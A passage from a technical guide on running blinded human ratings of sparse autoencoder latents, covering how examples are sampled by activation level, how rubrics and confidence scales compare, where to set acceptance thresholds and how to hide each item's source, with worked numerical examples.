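By default, examples come from the corpus used to train the SAE. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues got similar median scores from the Pile and another web collection, but 30% of latents in the large SAE were active no more than 200 times on the other collection, compared with 15% on the Pile. If two SAEs were trained on different corpora, taking examples from only one corpus will put the other SAE at a disadvantage.

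The main studies made the following choices.

| Study | Judge | Display | Activation levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One author | Nine tokens per example, logit effects | 11 evenly spaced levels |
| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* | Two authors | Examples, logit effects, contributions of earlier tokens and of attention heads | Strongest, plus randomly chosen ranges |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Two annotators | Ten whole sentences | Strongest only |
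| Paulo, Mallen and colleagues | Language model | 40 examples of 32 tokens | Strongest, random and quantiles compared |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Language model | Ten examples of up to 40 tokens | Strongest and quantiles compared |

### Three ways to sample activation levels

The last column of the table may matter most. Researchers use three main schemes:

- **Top examples only.** The display shows the strongest activations and nothing else.
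- **Activation intervals.** The organisers divide the range from zero to the latent's maximum into equally wide bands and draw the same number of examples from each. Bricken and colleagues used 11 evenly spaced levels and assigned each example to the nearest one.
- **Activation quantiles.** The organisers sort the examples by activation, split them into groups of equal size and draw the same number from each. Ten such groups are called deciles.

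To see how far apart these are, suppose that a latent's activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that the share above any value x is

$$P(X > x) = e^{-x}.$$

Suppose a latent's nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that weak activations are common and strong ones rare, as is typical of latents. Among about 22,000 activations, the maximum will be around 10, because the expected number above 10 is 22,000 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 1. About 63% of the activations lie below 1, and only 0.7% lie above 5.

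| Scheme | Examples shown | Expected number below 1 | Expected number above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One from each of 11 levels | 11 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| One from each decile | 10 | 6.3 | 0.07 |

The top ten examples are the strongest 0.05% of activations, all above about 7.7. Sampling by interval uses the whole-number levels from 0 to 10. The eight levels from 3 to 10 supply 73% of the display, but they cover only the activations above 2.5, which are about 8% of the total. Sampling by decile is the most representative, but the top decile starts at 2.3, so an example drawn from it will usually be of moderate strength. Only 7% of these displays would include any activation above 5.

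Item 217 would fit this distribution. Its three deadline rows, at 5.6 and above, would come from the strongest 0.4% of activations, while the umbrella, at 0.8, would be close to the median. Suppose the latent's activations above 2.5 are on deadlines and those below are on other uses of "by". A rater who saw the top ten examples would write "deadlines" and answer Yes. A rater who saw one example per decile would find about nine ordinary uses of "by", write "the word *by*" and quite possibly also answer Yes. If so, the two raters would give the same verdict but describe the latent differently. With intervals, a rater would see eight deadlines and three other uses, and would at least know that the mix needed explaining.

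Intervals have practical drawbacks. The highest level in the example contains about two activations, which may be too few to fill the display. The width of the levels also depends on the single largest activation. If one odd token had an activation of 20, each level would be two units wide, the lowest two would contain 95% of the activations, and several upper levels would be empty. The maximum also tends to rise with the amount of text searched, so organisers should search the same amount for every method.

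### Reweighting the scores

A study can oversample strong activations and still estimate what is true of all of them, provided that raters judge each level separately. If s is the share of examples at level k that fit the explanation, and w is the weight given to that level, the overall score is

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Suppose that raters find the following for the latent in the example.

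| Level | Examples that fit | Share of activations | Share of summed activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 39% | 9% |
| 1 | 20% | 38% | 35% |
| 2 | 50% | 14% | 27% |
| 3 to 10 | 100% | 8% | 29% |

Weighting all 11 levels equally gives a score of 80%. Weighting them by their share of activations gives 27%, which estimates how often the explanation holds on tokens where the latent is active. Weighting them by summed activation gives 50%, which estimates the share of the latent's contribution to the layer that fits the explanation, because a latent adds its direction in proportion to its activation. All three scores correctly summarize the same ratings, so researchers should choose one before they see the results.

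Reweighting cannot correct for a display that contains only top examples, because the other activations have no ratings to weight. It also magnifies errors at the lower levels. Here, levels 0 and 1 carry 77% of the weight by number of activations, and with one example from each, a single misreading could change the result completely. A study that plans to weight this way should draw more examples from those levels.

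For their automated scores, Bricken and colleagues tried weights that also represented all the text on which the latent was inactive. Most of their latents were active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so inactive text received nearly all the weight. An explanation could score well by predicting that the latent was almost never active. For a human study, it is more useful to weight only the active examples and test inactive ones separately.

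### How the choice changes results

Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from the whole activation range because they thought their earlier work had relied too much on top examples, which can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic. Their annotator formed one explanation for each latent or neuron, then used a 14-point rubric to score its activation intervals separately, 412 in all. The higher intervals fitted the explanations better than the lower ones. The procedure could account for part of this, since an annotator who bases an explanation on the most striking examples will find that the others fit less well. But a check of the Arabic latent that involved no annotator showed the same trend. The share of tokens in Arabic script rose from a quarter at the weakest activations to 98% above an activation of 5. The researchers suggest that a latent may point in a slightly different direction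 from the concept it should represent, which would show up mainly in its weak activations.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues compared the schemes by writing explanations from different samples and testing each on ten examples from every decile, along with silent texts. Explanations written from top examples did worse on average, especially in the lower deciles, though they were better at ruling out silent texts. Random and decile sampling gave very similar results. For one latent, the top examples suggested a buffer that separates or protects things. A broader sample showed that the latent also responded to "buff" and to Buffy, the television character. Using the broader sample raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

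Broad sampling can also hide a real pattern. For another latent, a model shown the top examples gave an explanation about food, leftovers and eating that scored 0.89, but from a broad sample it gave a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. A human rater shown only typical examples could fail in the same way, so there is good reason to include some top examples in any display.

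The choice of excerpts can also change how methods compare. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder latents in a sorting test. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten excerpts for each of two units and had to decide which unit another excerpt belonged to. Each set-up had 500 trials. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when all the excerpts came from the top of the activation range, but clearly worse when the ten shown for each unit included one from each decile.

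The likely reason also applies to human readers. The researchers found that a neuron's wider activations form several coherent clusters. Its ten strongest excerpts may all come from one cluster and look like a single concept, while excerpts drawn from every decile mix the clusters. A blind human study that showed only top examples could therefore find little difference between neurons and latents, even if its raters made no mistakes.

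The size of the gap is much less likely to carry over, and Shabalin and Piotrowski ran no systematic human evaluation. Their judge only had to match excerpts, which it might do from superficial cues such as whether they all contain computer code. A human rater has to find a concept. Automated and human scores also agree only moderately. When Paulo, Mallen and colleagues had people score explanations of 81 latents, the rank correlation with the detection scores was 0.59. The result for neurons also depends on the cutoff for counting a neuron as active. Neuron activations in these models are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers counted only the strongest neurons at each token. A looser cutoff would have put more weak activations into the lower deciles.

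Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, gave a language model four examples from each activation decile. They found that its explanations were less accurate for weaker deciles, and that accuracy fell faster for SAEs than for transcoders. A study that used only the top examples would miss part of the transcoders' advantage.

### Do weak activations matter?

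One objection to broad sampling is that weak activations are mostly noise. A latent adds its direction a twentieth as strongly at an activation of 0.5 as at 10, so a few odd examples at the bottom of the range may hardly affect the model. Bricken and colleagues make this argument for the Arabic latent. When they weighted its examples by activation, most of the total came from Arabic script. They consider the argument strong for their one-layer model but more heuristic for larger ones. The attention study also found that the "board" latent's false positives were in the lower part of its range, and suggested mundane reasons for them.

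But weak activations can add up. In the exponential example, activations below 1 supply 26% of the summed activation, those between 1 and 5 supply 70%, and those above 5 supply only 4%. A study that ignored everything below half the maximum would miss nearly all of the summed activation. The Arabic latent shows that some latents are cleaner than this, but a researcher can only find that out by looking at the weaker examples.

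Some apparent noise also turns out to be meaningful. Bricken and colleagues checked cases where their DNA latent was active but a simple test for strings of A, C, G and T found no DNA. In all but two of the cases they displayed, the text was in fact DNA. The test had missed sequences with spaces, for example, and a hurried rater could make the same mistake.

Researchers can measure whether weak activations affect the model by switching the latent off on those examples and seeing how the predictions change. Bricken and colleagues did this for the Arabic latent and found that activations about half as strong as the top examples still helped the model predict Arabic script, but they did not test the weakest activations. If the effect below some threshold is negligible, a study can reasonably exclude those activations. It should then say that its result applies only above the threshold and report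 how much of the summed activation remains. In the example, a threshold of 2.5 would make the deadline latent perfectly consistent and leave 29% of its summed activation.

### Testing explanations on a wider sample

A sample of only activating examples leaves out the texts on which the latent does not activate. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes perhaps the most common test of an explanation, in which people see highly activating inputs and count how many fit. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that this measures only recall, the share of the neuron's activating inputs that the explanation covers. An explanation can achieve perfect recall by being too broad, as with "English text", which fits every row of item 217.

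In one study of neurons in image models, each crowdworker saw an explanation and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the concept described. The explanation's score was the correlation, over the whole image collection, between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept. An explanation that was too broad would score lower because some images would contain the concept without activating the neuron.

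Labelling every image would have cost about $600 for one neuron and one explanation. Choosing a few at random fails because most concepts are rare, so a small sample may contain no instance at all. The researchers used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. If p is the probability of choosing an image uniformly and q is its actual probability of being chosen, the estimated correlation is

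$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{w_1 \bar{a}_1 \bar{c}_1 + w_2 \bar{a}_2 \bar{c}_2 + \dots + w_n \bar{a}_n \bar{c}_n}{n},$$

where n is the number of images in the sample, w is each image's p divided by its q, and ā and c̄ are the activation and the concept label, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An image that is ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts for a tenth as much. The ideal q favours images where the product of ā and c̄ is large, but nobody knows the labels in advance, so Oikarinen and colleagues used an image model's guesses. This needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

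The workers also got about 13% of labels wrong. If a concept appears in 1% of images, that error rate produces roughly 15 false positives for every true positive. The researchers therefore combined the answers using Bayes' rule, with the image model's guess as the starting probability. This cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. They could then test 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs for $720, with two workers labelling each of 90 images per pair. The best explanation method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations, but its correlation averaged only about 0.19.

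The same approach could work for text latents. One rater would write an explanation, and others would mark which texts fit it without seeing the activations. If no model is available to guess the labels, organisers can make the sampling probability q roughly proportional to the square of the activation, adding a small constant so that texts with no activation can also be selected. This was less efficient than using the image model but still much better than uniform sampling. The savings may differ for SAEs. Broad sampling may also be less necessary, because Oikarinen and colleagues expect SAE latents to be more monosemantic than neurons, and so easier to describe from strong activations alone. Text also takes longer to judge than a picture, and crowdworkers without specialist knowledge may favour simple explanations over correct technical ones.

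## Rubrics and confidence scales

After studying a latent's examples and logit effects, a rater records a judgement in a form that the organisers can count. In some studies this is a single word, and in others it is a score with several parts. The choice of scale affects how long each item takes to rate. It also affects what a high percentage means, because two scales can measure different properties of the same latent.

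### Anthropic's 14-point rubric

The most detailed scale is from Bricken and colleagues (2023). Team members Nick Turner and Adam Jermyn devised it, and Jermyn scored a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. For each one, Jermyn first formed an interpretation from the tokens it promoted and from examples at all levels of activation, then gave five ratings.

| What the annotator rated | Points |
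|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0 to 3 |
| How well the most active tokens, printed in bold, fit it | 0 to 5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0 to 3 |
| Whether promoted tokens that fit had clearly larger effects than those that did not | 0 or 1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0 to 3 |

The score is the sum of the ratings. The individual maximums add up to 15, but the highest possible total is 14, because the separation point is available only when some promoted tokens don't fit, which rules out a 3 for logit effects.

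Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals, one at a time, from 162 latents and neurons, or about 2.5 intervals each. Scoring all 11 intervals for each would have taken 1,782 scores. The researchers said the sample was small because the method was labour-intensive.

The median latent interval scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0. Bricken and colleagues took 12 to mean that the annotator had a confident, specific and consistent hypothesis that made sense of the logit effects. They considered latents scoring above 8 "quite interpretable" but described this cutoff as very subjective.

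One of their automated tests resembles the logit rating. A language model read an explanation and had to say whether the latent or neuron promoted a given token. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. That gap is much less dramatic than 12 against 0, partly because of how the rubric treats a failure to find any hypothesis.

### Scoring two latents

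Item 217 is a mixed case because it is active on deadlines and on other uses of "by". For a clean case, suppose item 218 looks like this.

| Activation | Text, with the active token in bold |
|---|---|
| 9.8 | She played the sonata in **B** flat minor. |
| 7.7 | The choir closed with the Mass in **B** minor. |
| 5.1 | His prelude in **C** sharp became famous. |
| 2.6 | The singer moved the song from **G** down to E. |
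| 0.9 | Tune the lowest string to **D**. |

Item 218 strongly promotes "flat", "minor", "major" and "sharp", and weakly promotes "ship" and "ette". A rater interprets item 218 as "letters that name musical notes and keys" and item 217 as "deadlines", and scores the top and bottom intervals of each.

| Rating | 218, top | 218, bottom | 217, top | 217, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (0–3) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
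| Fit of active tokens (0–5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fit of promoted tokens (0–3) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Separation (0–1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specificity (0–3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **14** | **14** | **13** | **8** |

In the top interval, the mixed latent scores only one point lower than the clean one. In the bottom interval, the mixed latent still scores 8, even though "deadlines" explains nothing there. A rater with a confidence of 3 would have given it 9, which counts as quite interpretable.

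Another rater might interpret item 217 as "short grammatical words such as *by* and *until*". Every row fits, so the active tokens score 5 in both intervals. But the promoted tokens fit poorly (1), the interpretation is vague (1), and the rater is moderately confident (2), for a total of 9 in each interval. The specificity rating works as intended in the top interval, where the precise interpretation outscores the vague one 13 to 9, but in the bottom interval the vague one scores one point higher.

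### What the total conceals

Only one of the five ratings is likely to change much between intervals. The annotator forms a single interpretation for the whole latent, so its specificity stays the same, and the promoted tokens are the same at every level of activation. If the annotator's confidence also stays the same, a latent can earn nine points (3 for confidence, 3 for logit effects and 3 for specificity) and pass the cutoff of 8 even in an interval where no token fits the interpretation. The paper gives no breakdown of the totals, so it is unclear how often this happened.

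Very different latents can also have the same total. If the separation point counts as part of a logit rating out of 3, there are ten ways to lose two points and finish on 12. One latent might get full marks for the evidence but only 1 for confidence from a hesitant rater. Another might have a fully confident rater but get only 3 out of 5 for its active tokens. A study of whether latents respond to one thing should treat these two cases differently. The simplest remedy is to publish the ratings separately. Organisers who need a single verdict can also require a minimum rating for the fit of the active tokens, such as 4, however confident the rater is.

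The separation point creates a smaller anomaly. Item 218 received 2 for its promoted tokens and 1 for separation, for a total of 3, which is also the perfect score given to a latent that promotes no irrelevant tokens. This is defensible because the logit effects cover the model's whole vocabulary, and a latent may slightly promote unrelated tokens whose directions overlap with its own. Those tokens probably matter little if the relevant ones clearly stand out. But a logit rating of 1 with separation also equals a rating of 2 without it, and latents with those ratings may have little in common.

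A rater with no interpretation will give zero, or close to it, on all five ratings, because confidence, fit to the tokens and specificity all depend on having one. A neuron that narrowly fails to suggest a hypothesis therefore scores 0, the same as one that responds to pure noise, while a neuron that suggests even a mediocre hypothesis may score 5 or 6. The medians of 12 for latents and 0 for neurons show that the annotator could usually interpret latents and usually could not interpret neurons, but the 12 points between them are not equal steps.

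An average score can hide how often raters fail to find a hypothesis. Suppose they find one for 80% of method A's latents, with an average score of 12 points, and for 96% of method B's latents, with an average of 10. If the remaining latents score 0, both methods average 9.6, even though method A fails more often and scores higher when it succeeds. Reporting the share of latents with a hypothesis, and the scores for those latents alone, would show this difference to a researcher choosing between the methods.

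### Confidence depends on the rater

A confidence rating depends on what the rater knows. A rater who thought to decode the strings that activate the base64 latent could be certain of its pattern, while one who didn't would give it a low score, even though the latent is equally monosemantic.

Ratings also depend on temperament, since some people rarely give the top mark and others give it whenever they have a plausible idea. A single blinded annotator applies the same habit to latents and neurons, though it affects only the items for which the annotator has a hypothesis. With several raters, the differences between them cancel out only if each rates the same number of items from every method, as in the JumpReLU study.

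Scoring confidence also counts some evidence twice. A rater is usually confident because the active tokens fit the interpretation, and that fit already has its own rating. In the Anthropic rubric, confidence and specificity together account for six of the 14 points, one more than the fit of the active tokens.

The rubric also cannot record a rater's confidence that a neuron has no single interpretation. One rater may see citations in one row and Korean text in the next, and be sure that the neuron responds to several unrelated things. Another may have no idea what the neuron responds to. Both give 0 because neither has an interpretation to be confident in, although the first has good evidence of polysemanticity and the second has very little evidence of anything. Asking "How sure are you of your verdict?" would distinguish them, because a rater can be confident in a verdict of No.

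For these reasons it is better to collect confidence separately than to add it to a total. Organisers can then test whether it tracks accuracy. After rating a latent, the rater could see several pairs of new texts, where only one text in each pair activates the latent, and use their written explanation to pick it. If the rater picks the right text 90% of the time with their most confident explanations and 60% with their least confident, their confidence ratings are informative. If both figures are 75%, the ratings mostly reflect mood or habit. Organisers can also use low confidence to identify items that need a second opinion from someone with the right expertise.

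### Yes, Maybe or No

Google DeepMind's studies of Gated and JumpReLU SAEs used a much simpler scale. Raters wrote an explanation, then chose "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". This is quick, and most people can keep three categories in mind through a long session.

The difficulty is "Maybe", which can describe either the latent or the rater. Suppose that three people give this answer to item 217:

- One writes "deadlines, plus some other uses of *by*" and is certain that the latent mixes the two.
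- One writes "deadlines?" and suspects that the weak rows are noise, but isn't sure.
- One writes nothing, having failed to find a pattern that seemed to be there.

Raters can answer "Maybe" for different reasons. One may find the latent partly interpretable, another might have said "Yes" after seeing more examples, and a third may say "Maybe" where a less hopeful rater might have said "No". Counting every "Maybe" as half a "Yes" treats all three answers as the same finding, although only the first describes a partly interpretable latent.

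The instructions can prevent raters from using "Maybe" in different senses by giving it a single meaning. For example, "Maybe" could mean that an explanation fits most of the examples but clearly fails on some, with a separate box for "I can't tell". The written explanations also help, since a reader can often work out from them what the rater meant by "Maybe".

### One to five

A scale from Anthropic's interpretability team falls between these extremes. Two team members, Cunningham and Conerly, used it in a June 2024 update. Anthropic asked readers to treat the update's results like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting, not as a mature paper. Other researchers have since adopted the scale. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives its wording. The last column below applies it to an invented display of ten examples.

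| Score | Wording | A display that would earn it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Clear pattern with no deviating examples" | Ten deadlines |
| 4 | "Clear pattern with one or two deviating examples" | Nine deadlines and an umbrella |
| 3 | "Clear overall pattern but quite a few examples not fitting that pattern" | Six deadlines and four stray sentences |
| 2 | "Broad consistent theme but lacking structure" | Ten sentences loosely about office life |
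| 1 | "No discernible pattern" | Ten unrelated sentences |

These descriptions depend less on the rater's temperament than "Maybe" does, because a rater can count deviating examples. But what that count means depends on how many examples are shown. Two deviating examples are 20% of a set of 10 and 5% of a set of 40, yet a rater could give a 4 in either case. A study that uses this scale should show the same number of examples for every latent and report that number.

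The scale also combines two measures, how clear the pattern is and how many examples break it. From 5 down to 3, the pattern is clear and the exceptions increase. At 2, the theme is vague, but there may be no exceptions. The scale therefore ranks a latent with six examples about deadlines and four unrelated ones above a latent whose examples are all about office life, though it isn't obvious that the first is more interpretable. It has no obvious score for a latent with five examples about deadlines and five about recipes, since each half has a clear pattern. And because the scale covers only activating examples, an explanation as broad as "English text" could earn a 5, whereas it would have lost points for its lack of specificity under the 2023 rubric.

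Wang and colleagues used the scale in a blinded comparison of two SAEs. They had found that attention layer outputs occupy a relatively small part of the available space, with an effective dimensionality of about 60% of the maximum. Latents whose starting directions point outside that region tend to die during training. They therefore started the latents inside the region and used the blinded ratings to check that quality had not fallen as more latents survived.

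They rated 100 randomly sampled latents, 50 from an SAE with the new starting directions and 50 from a standard TopK SAE.

| Score | New starting directions | Standard TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |

The distributions are nearly identical, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference. They had expected this because their method changes where training starts and leaves the SAE's design unchanged. But with 50 latents on each side, the comparison could easily miss a real gap of 10 percentage points in the share scoring 4 or 5. It also didn't include neurons or shuffled displays as controls, so it can't show that the raters would have noticed a worse SAE.

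When two SAEs tie on rated quality, the one with more live latents has more interpretable latents. In a related comparison by Wang and colleagues, the SAE with the new starting directions had 25,520 live latents and the standard one had 10,371. If the ratings are representative of such SAEs, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as interpretable, the new method yields about 15,800 interpretable latents and the standard one about 6,200. A rating study that reported only the tie in quality would miss most of this benefit.

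### Zero to one hundred

Raters for *Sparse Feature Circuits* gave each latent or neuron two scores from 0 to 100, one for interpretability and one for the complexity of its meaning. A single score would not clearly distinguish these qualities. For example, a latent that responds to broken promises might be slightly harder to interpret than a very simple one that responds only to the word "nature", but much more interesting.

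A 101-point scale can record small preferences that "Yes" and "No" would hide, but people probably can't use it that finely. A rater who gives a latent 63 today could easily give it 70 tomorrow, and many people will stick to round numbers. One rater's 60 may also be another's 80 unless the instructions describe several points on the scale. The team expected that a random sample of people would have varied more than its machine learning researchers did.

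### Comparing the scales

| Scale | What the rater supplies | Possible scores | What a middling score can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/Maybe/No | Explanation and one label | 3 | A partial pattern or an unsure rater |
| One to five | One score | 5 | A clear pattern with many exceptions |
| 14-point rubric | Interpretation and five ratings | 15 | Weakness in any of the five ratings |
| 0 to 100 | Description and two ratings | 101 for each rating | Whatever the rater takes it to mean |

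Reading the examples probably takes longer than choosing a score, so a five-point scale should take little more time than a three-point one. The 14-point rubric is slower because the rater has to consider the logit effects separately and return to the same latent for several intervals.

Finer scales matter most when both methods are good. Suppose a new SAE moves 20 of 50 latents from "clear pattern with an exception or two" to "clear pattern with none". On a three-point scale, raters might answer Yes for all 20 both before and after, so the scores would not show the improvement. On the five-point scale, the average would rise by 0.4. When the gap between methods is large, as it was between latents and neurons in 2023, almost any scale will show it.

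### A pattern, or only one pattern

The wording of the question can matter more than the number of points on the scale. The Gated SAE study and the later JumpReLU study both used "Yes", "Maybe" and "No", but a Yes meant something different in each. Raters in the Gated SAE study decided whether an explanation existed for the latent's behaviour, particularly on its strongest examples. In the JumpReLU study, they saw examples from the latent's whole activation range and then judged whether it was mostly monosemantic.

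Suppose a neuron's strongest examples are all Korean text and its weaker ones are a mixture of citations, dialogue and HTTP requests. A rater can honestly answer Yes to "Is there an explanation, especially for the top examples?" and No to "Is this mostly monosemantic?" Studies that use the first question will tend to report higher percentages, with the greatest difference for polysemantic units. The first question could therefore make neurons look closer to latents in interpretability than they are.

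The second question, whether there is only one pattern, is harder to answer. A rater can establish that a pattern exists from a few examples, but has to look for a second pattern before concluding that there is only one. A Yes to this question therefore means only that the rater found no second pattern in the examples shown.

Raters can also disagree about what counts as one pattern. "Deadlines and appointments" could be two concepts, or one called "scheduled times", and an ingenious rater can find a phrase that covers almost any pair. The specificity rating in the Anthropic rubric discourages such broad phrases, but the rubric has no item that directly covers whether the interpretation is a single concept. A rater who interpreted the neuron as "Korean text, citations, dialogue or HTTP requests" could give that interpretation high marks for fit and, since each part is precise, perhaps for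 specificity as well.

Organisers can avoid much of this trouble by asking raters first whether there is a clear pattern, and then whether a second, unrelated pattern accounts for more than one or two stray examples. For item 217, both answers would probably be "Yes", which is more informative than a single "Maybe".

### Why the explanation comes first

In the Anthropic rubric, the annotator must form an interpretation before giving any score, because the ratings refer to it. The same order also helps with shorter scales, and the rater should write the interpretation down.

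A display can feel coherent even when no one could state a pattern in it, as random sentences sometimes did to the annotators in the BERT study. A rater who has to complete "sentences about ___" may find that nothing fits. A written explanation also stops the rater from changing the pattern between rows. Without one, a rater can accept the first three rows of item 217 because they are about deadlines, the fourth because it contains "by", and the fifth because it resembles the fourth, and still think that every row fit the same pattern.

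Explanations are less useful when raters write them after scoring. A rater who has already clicked "Yes" has a reason to justify that answer, and the easiest way is to write a broad phrase.

Written descriptions also let other people check the raters' work. *Sparse Feature Circuits* found from these descriptions that its raters were overlooking grammar. With only the scores, a latent for plural nouns that confused its raters would have looked like a bad latent.

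Raters who write an explanation before scoring may settle on it too early. A rater who decides on "deadlines" after three rows may read the remaining rows as confirmation, or dismiss them as noise. Raters should therefore look through the entire display before writing. They should also be free to revise the explanation, as long as the interface keeps both versions and they score every example against the final one.

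### Where to set the bar

Even with a clear question, someone has to decide how many exceptions a latent can have and still count as interpretable. The ratings by Wang and colleagues show how much this decision matters.

| Lowest score that counts as interpretable | New starting directions | Standard TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 36% |
| 4 | 62% | 60% |
| 3 | 74% | 72% |
| 2 | 84% | 84% |

The same 100 ratings can give a headline figure of 84% or about 35%, but the gap between the two SAEs is never more than two percentage points.

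The two raters for *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* described their bar as relatively high. They said, for example, that a latent should show a clear pattern in all 20 of its strongest examples and throughout a random selection of weaker ones. Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, the share of latents that passed ranged from 60% to 97% and averaged 80%. In one layer of Gemma 2B, 66% passed.

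To see how demanding such a bar is, suppose that an explanation fits a share q of a latent's examples, and that the display contains n of them chosen independently. The chance that every one fits is

$$P(\text{no misfits}) = q^n.$$

With 20 examples, allowing one or two misfits makes a large difference.

| Share of examples that the explanation fits | Passes if all 20 must fit | Passes with at most one misfit | Passes with at most two misfits |
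|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 36% | 74% | 92% |
| 90% | 12% | 39% | 68% |

A latent whose explanation is right 95% of the time would usually fail the strict test and nearly always pass the most lenient one. The strict test gets harder as raters see more examples, and with 40 examples the same latent would pass only 13% of the time. Real latents may pass more often on their top 20 examples, because the strongest examples tend to be the cleanest, but the weaker examples would then be harder to pass.

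If the raters applied their stated bar consistently, their 80% average is more impressive than the same figure from raters who allowed several exceptions. But the example they gave doesn't specify how closely each text must fit, so two people who both require a "clear pattern" may still disagree about a given item. Sampling only 30 latents per SAE adds uncertainty too. The layer that scored 60% has a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 77%.

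A written acceptance standard is easier to compare across studies when it comes with worked examples. Organisers can publish a few borderline displays with the correct verdict under the standard and the reason for it. Even better, raters in different studies could judge the same set of displays. If one group accepts 8 out of 20 and the other accepts 14, readers will know that the second group is more lenient and that its higher percentages may not mean a better SAE.

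## Hiding the source and running the session

Once the organisers have sampled the latents, designed the displays and written the rubric, they have to show raters every item without revealing its source. They do most of the work of hiding the source before the first rating.

### The procedure

1. Write down the exclusion rules and the planned analysis, and keep a dated copy. The rules should cover which latents are too rare to show, what to do with a broken display, how to count "Maybe" and which comparison is the main one.
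2. Give every item a random code, and make a key that lists each code with the item's source, layer, site and original number.
3. Render all items with one template, using the same number of examples, the same context window, the same colours and the same scale for activations.
4. Shuffle the items from all conditions together, in a new order for each rater.
5. Give the key to someone who does not rate.
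6. Save every rating when the rater enters it, with the written explanation, the time and any later change.
7. After the last rating, lock the file. Only then open the key and run the planned analysis.

Items need random codes because their original numbers can reveal their source. Bricken and colleagues compared a layer of 512 neurons with an SAE of 4,096 latents, so a unit numbered 3,000 could only be a latent. Organisers who remove the number from the display may still leave it in a file name, a web address or the title of a browser tab.

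The scale of the activations can also reveal an item's source. The strongest activation shown for item 217 is 9.3, while a neuron from the same layer might peak at 0.9. If the display prints raw values, raters will soon notice that some items have much smaller numbers than others. Printing each activation as a percentage of the strongest one shown for that item avoids this. The rows of item 217 would then read 100, 87, 60, 24 and 9, and the umbrella would still look weak.

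Latents from all conditions have to be shuffled together, because rating one condition in a separate batch gives raters a clue to its source. Raters in the Gated SAE study knew the site of one model's attention latents because they rated those latents in a separate batch.

If everyone on a small team wants to rate, a script can generate the codes and write the key to a file that nobody opens until the end. This relies on trust, but it prevents accidental unblinding. The team can also test its analysis code on made-up labels before opening the key, so that nobody has to choose between two ways of counting after seeing which one favours the new method.

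### Fifty latents from each method

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda ran a simple and nearly complete version of this procedure in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). They wanted to use transcoders to trace computations through a model's MLP layers, but this would help little if transcoder latents were harder to understand than SAE latents.

The researchers drew 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a small language model. A transcoder takes the MLP's input, so they trained the SAE on that input too. Before the rating began, they found each latent's strongest activating examples in part of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They then shuffled the 100 latents and displayed the examples without showing whether each latent came from the transcoder or the SAE. They recorded whether each latent seemed to have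 an interpretable pattern, and looked up the sources only after examining every latent.

| Verdict | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of latent are about equally interpretable. The counts fit that conclusion, since a gap of three latents is well within the margin of error. Dunefsky and colleagues do not report how many people rated the latents, and the raters saw only the strongest examples.

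The organisers also have to set exclusion rules before anyone opens the key, because the gap is small enough that dropping a few latents could reverse it. Suppose somebody had opened the key, noticed that the four uninterpretable SAE latents had few activating examples, and dropped them. The SAE's score would have risen from 38 out of 50 (76%) to 38 out of 46 (83%), just ahead of the transcoder's 82%. Requiring a minimum number of examples is reasonable, but only if the organisers choose the minimum without knowing which latents it will remove.

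### An earlier blind test of neurons

Researchers at Anthropic had rated neurons blind two years earlier. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing the model itself. They replaced the function that a standard model applies inside its MLP layers with one they called SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

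The softmax gives each number in a list a share, with the largest numbers getting most of the total of 1. Multiplying each number by its share suppresses small values that occur beside large ones, so the list (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept spread thinly over many neurons shrinks, while one concentrated in a single neuron stays large. This should make the model more likely to represent concepts with their own neurons.

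The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, with and without SoLU. They took 60 neurons from each of these ten models and another 60 from a 16-layer model that had the SoLU models' extra normalisation step but not SoLU itself, for a total of 660. Raters saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each came from. A typical display had 20 snippets, each a few paragraphs long, with active tokens shaded red by activation strength. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

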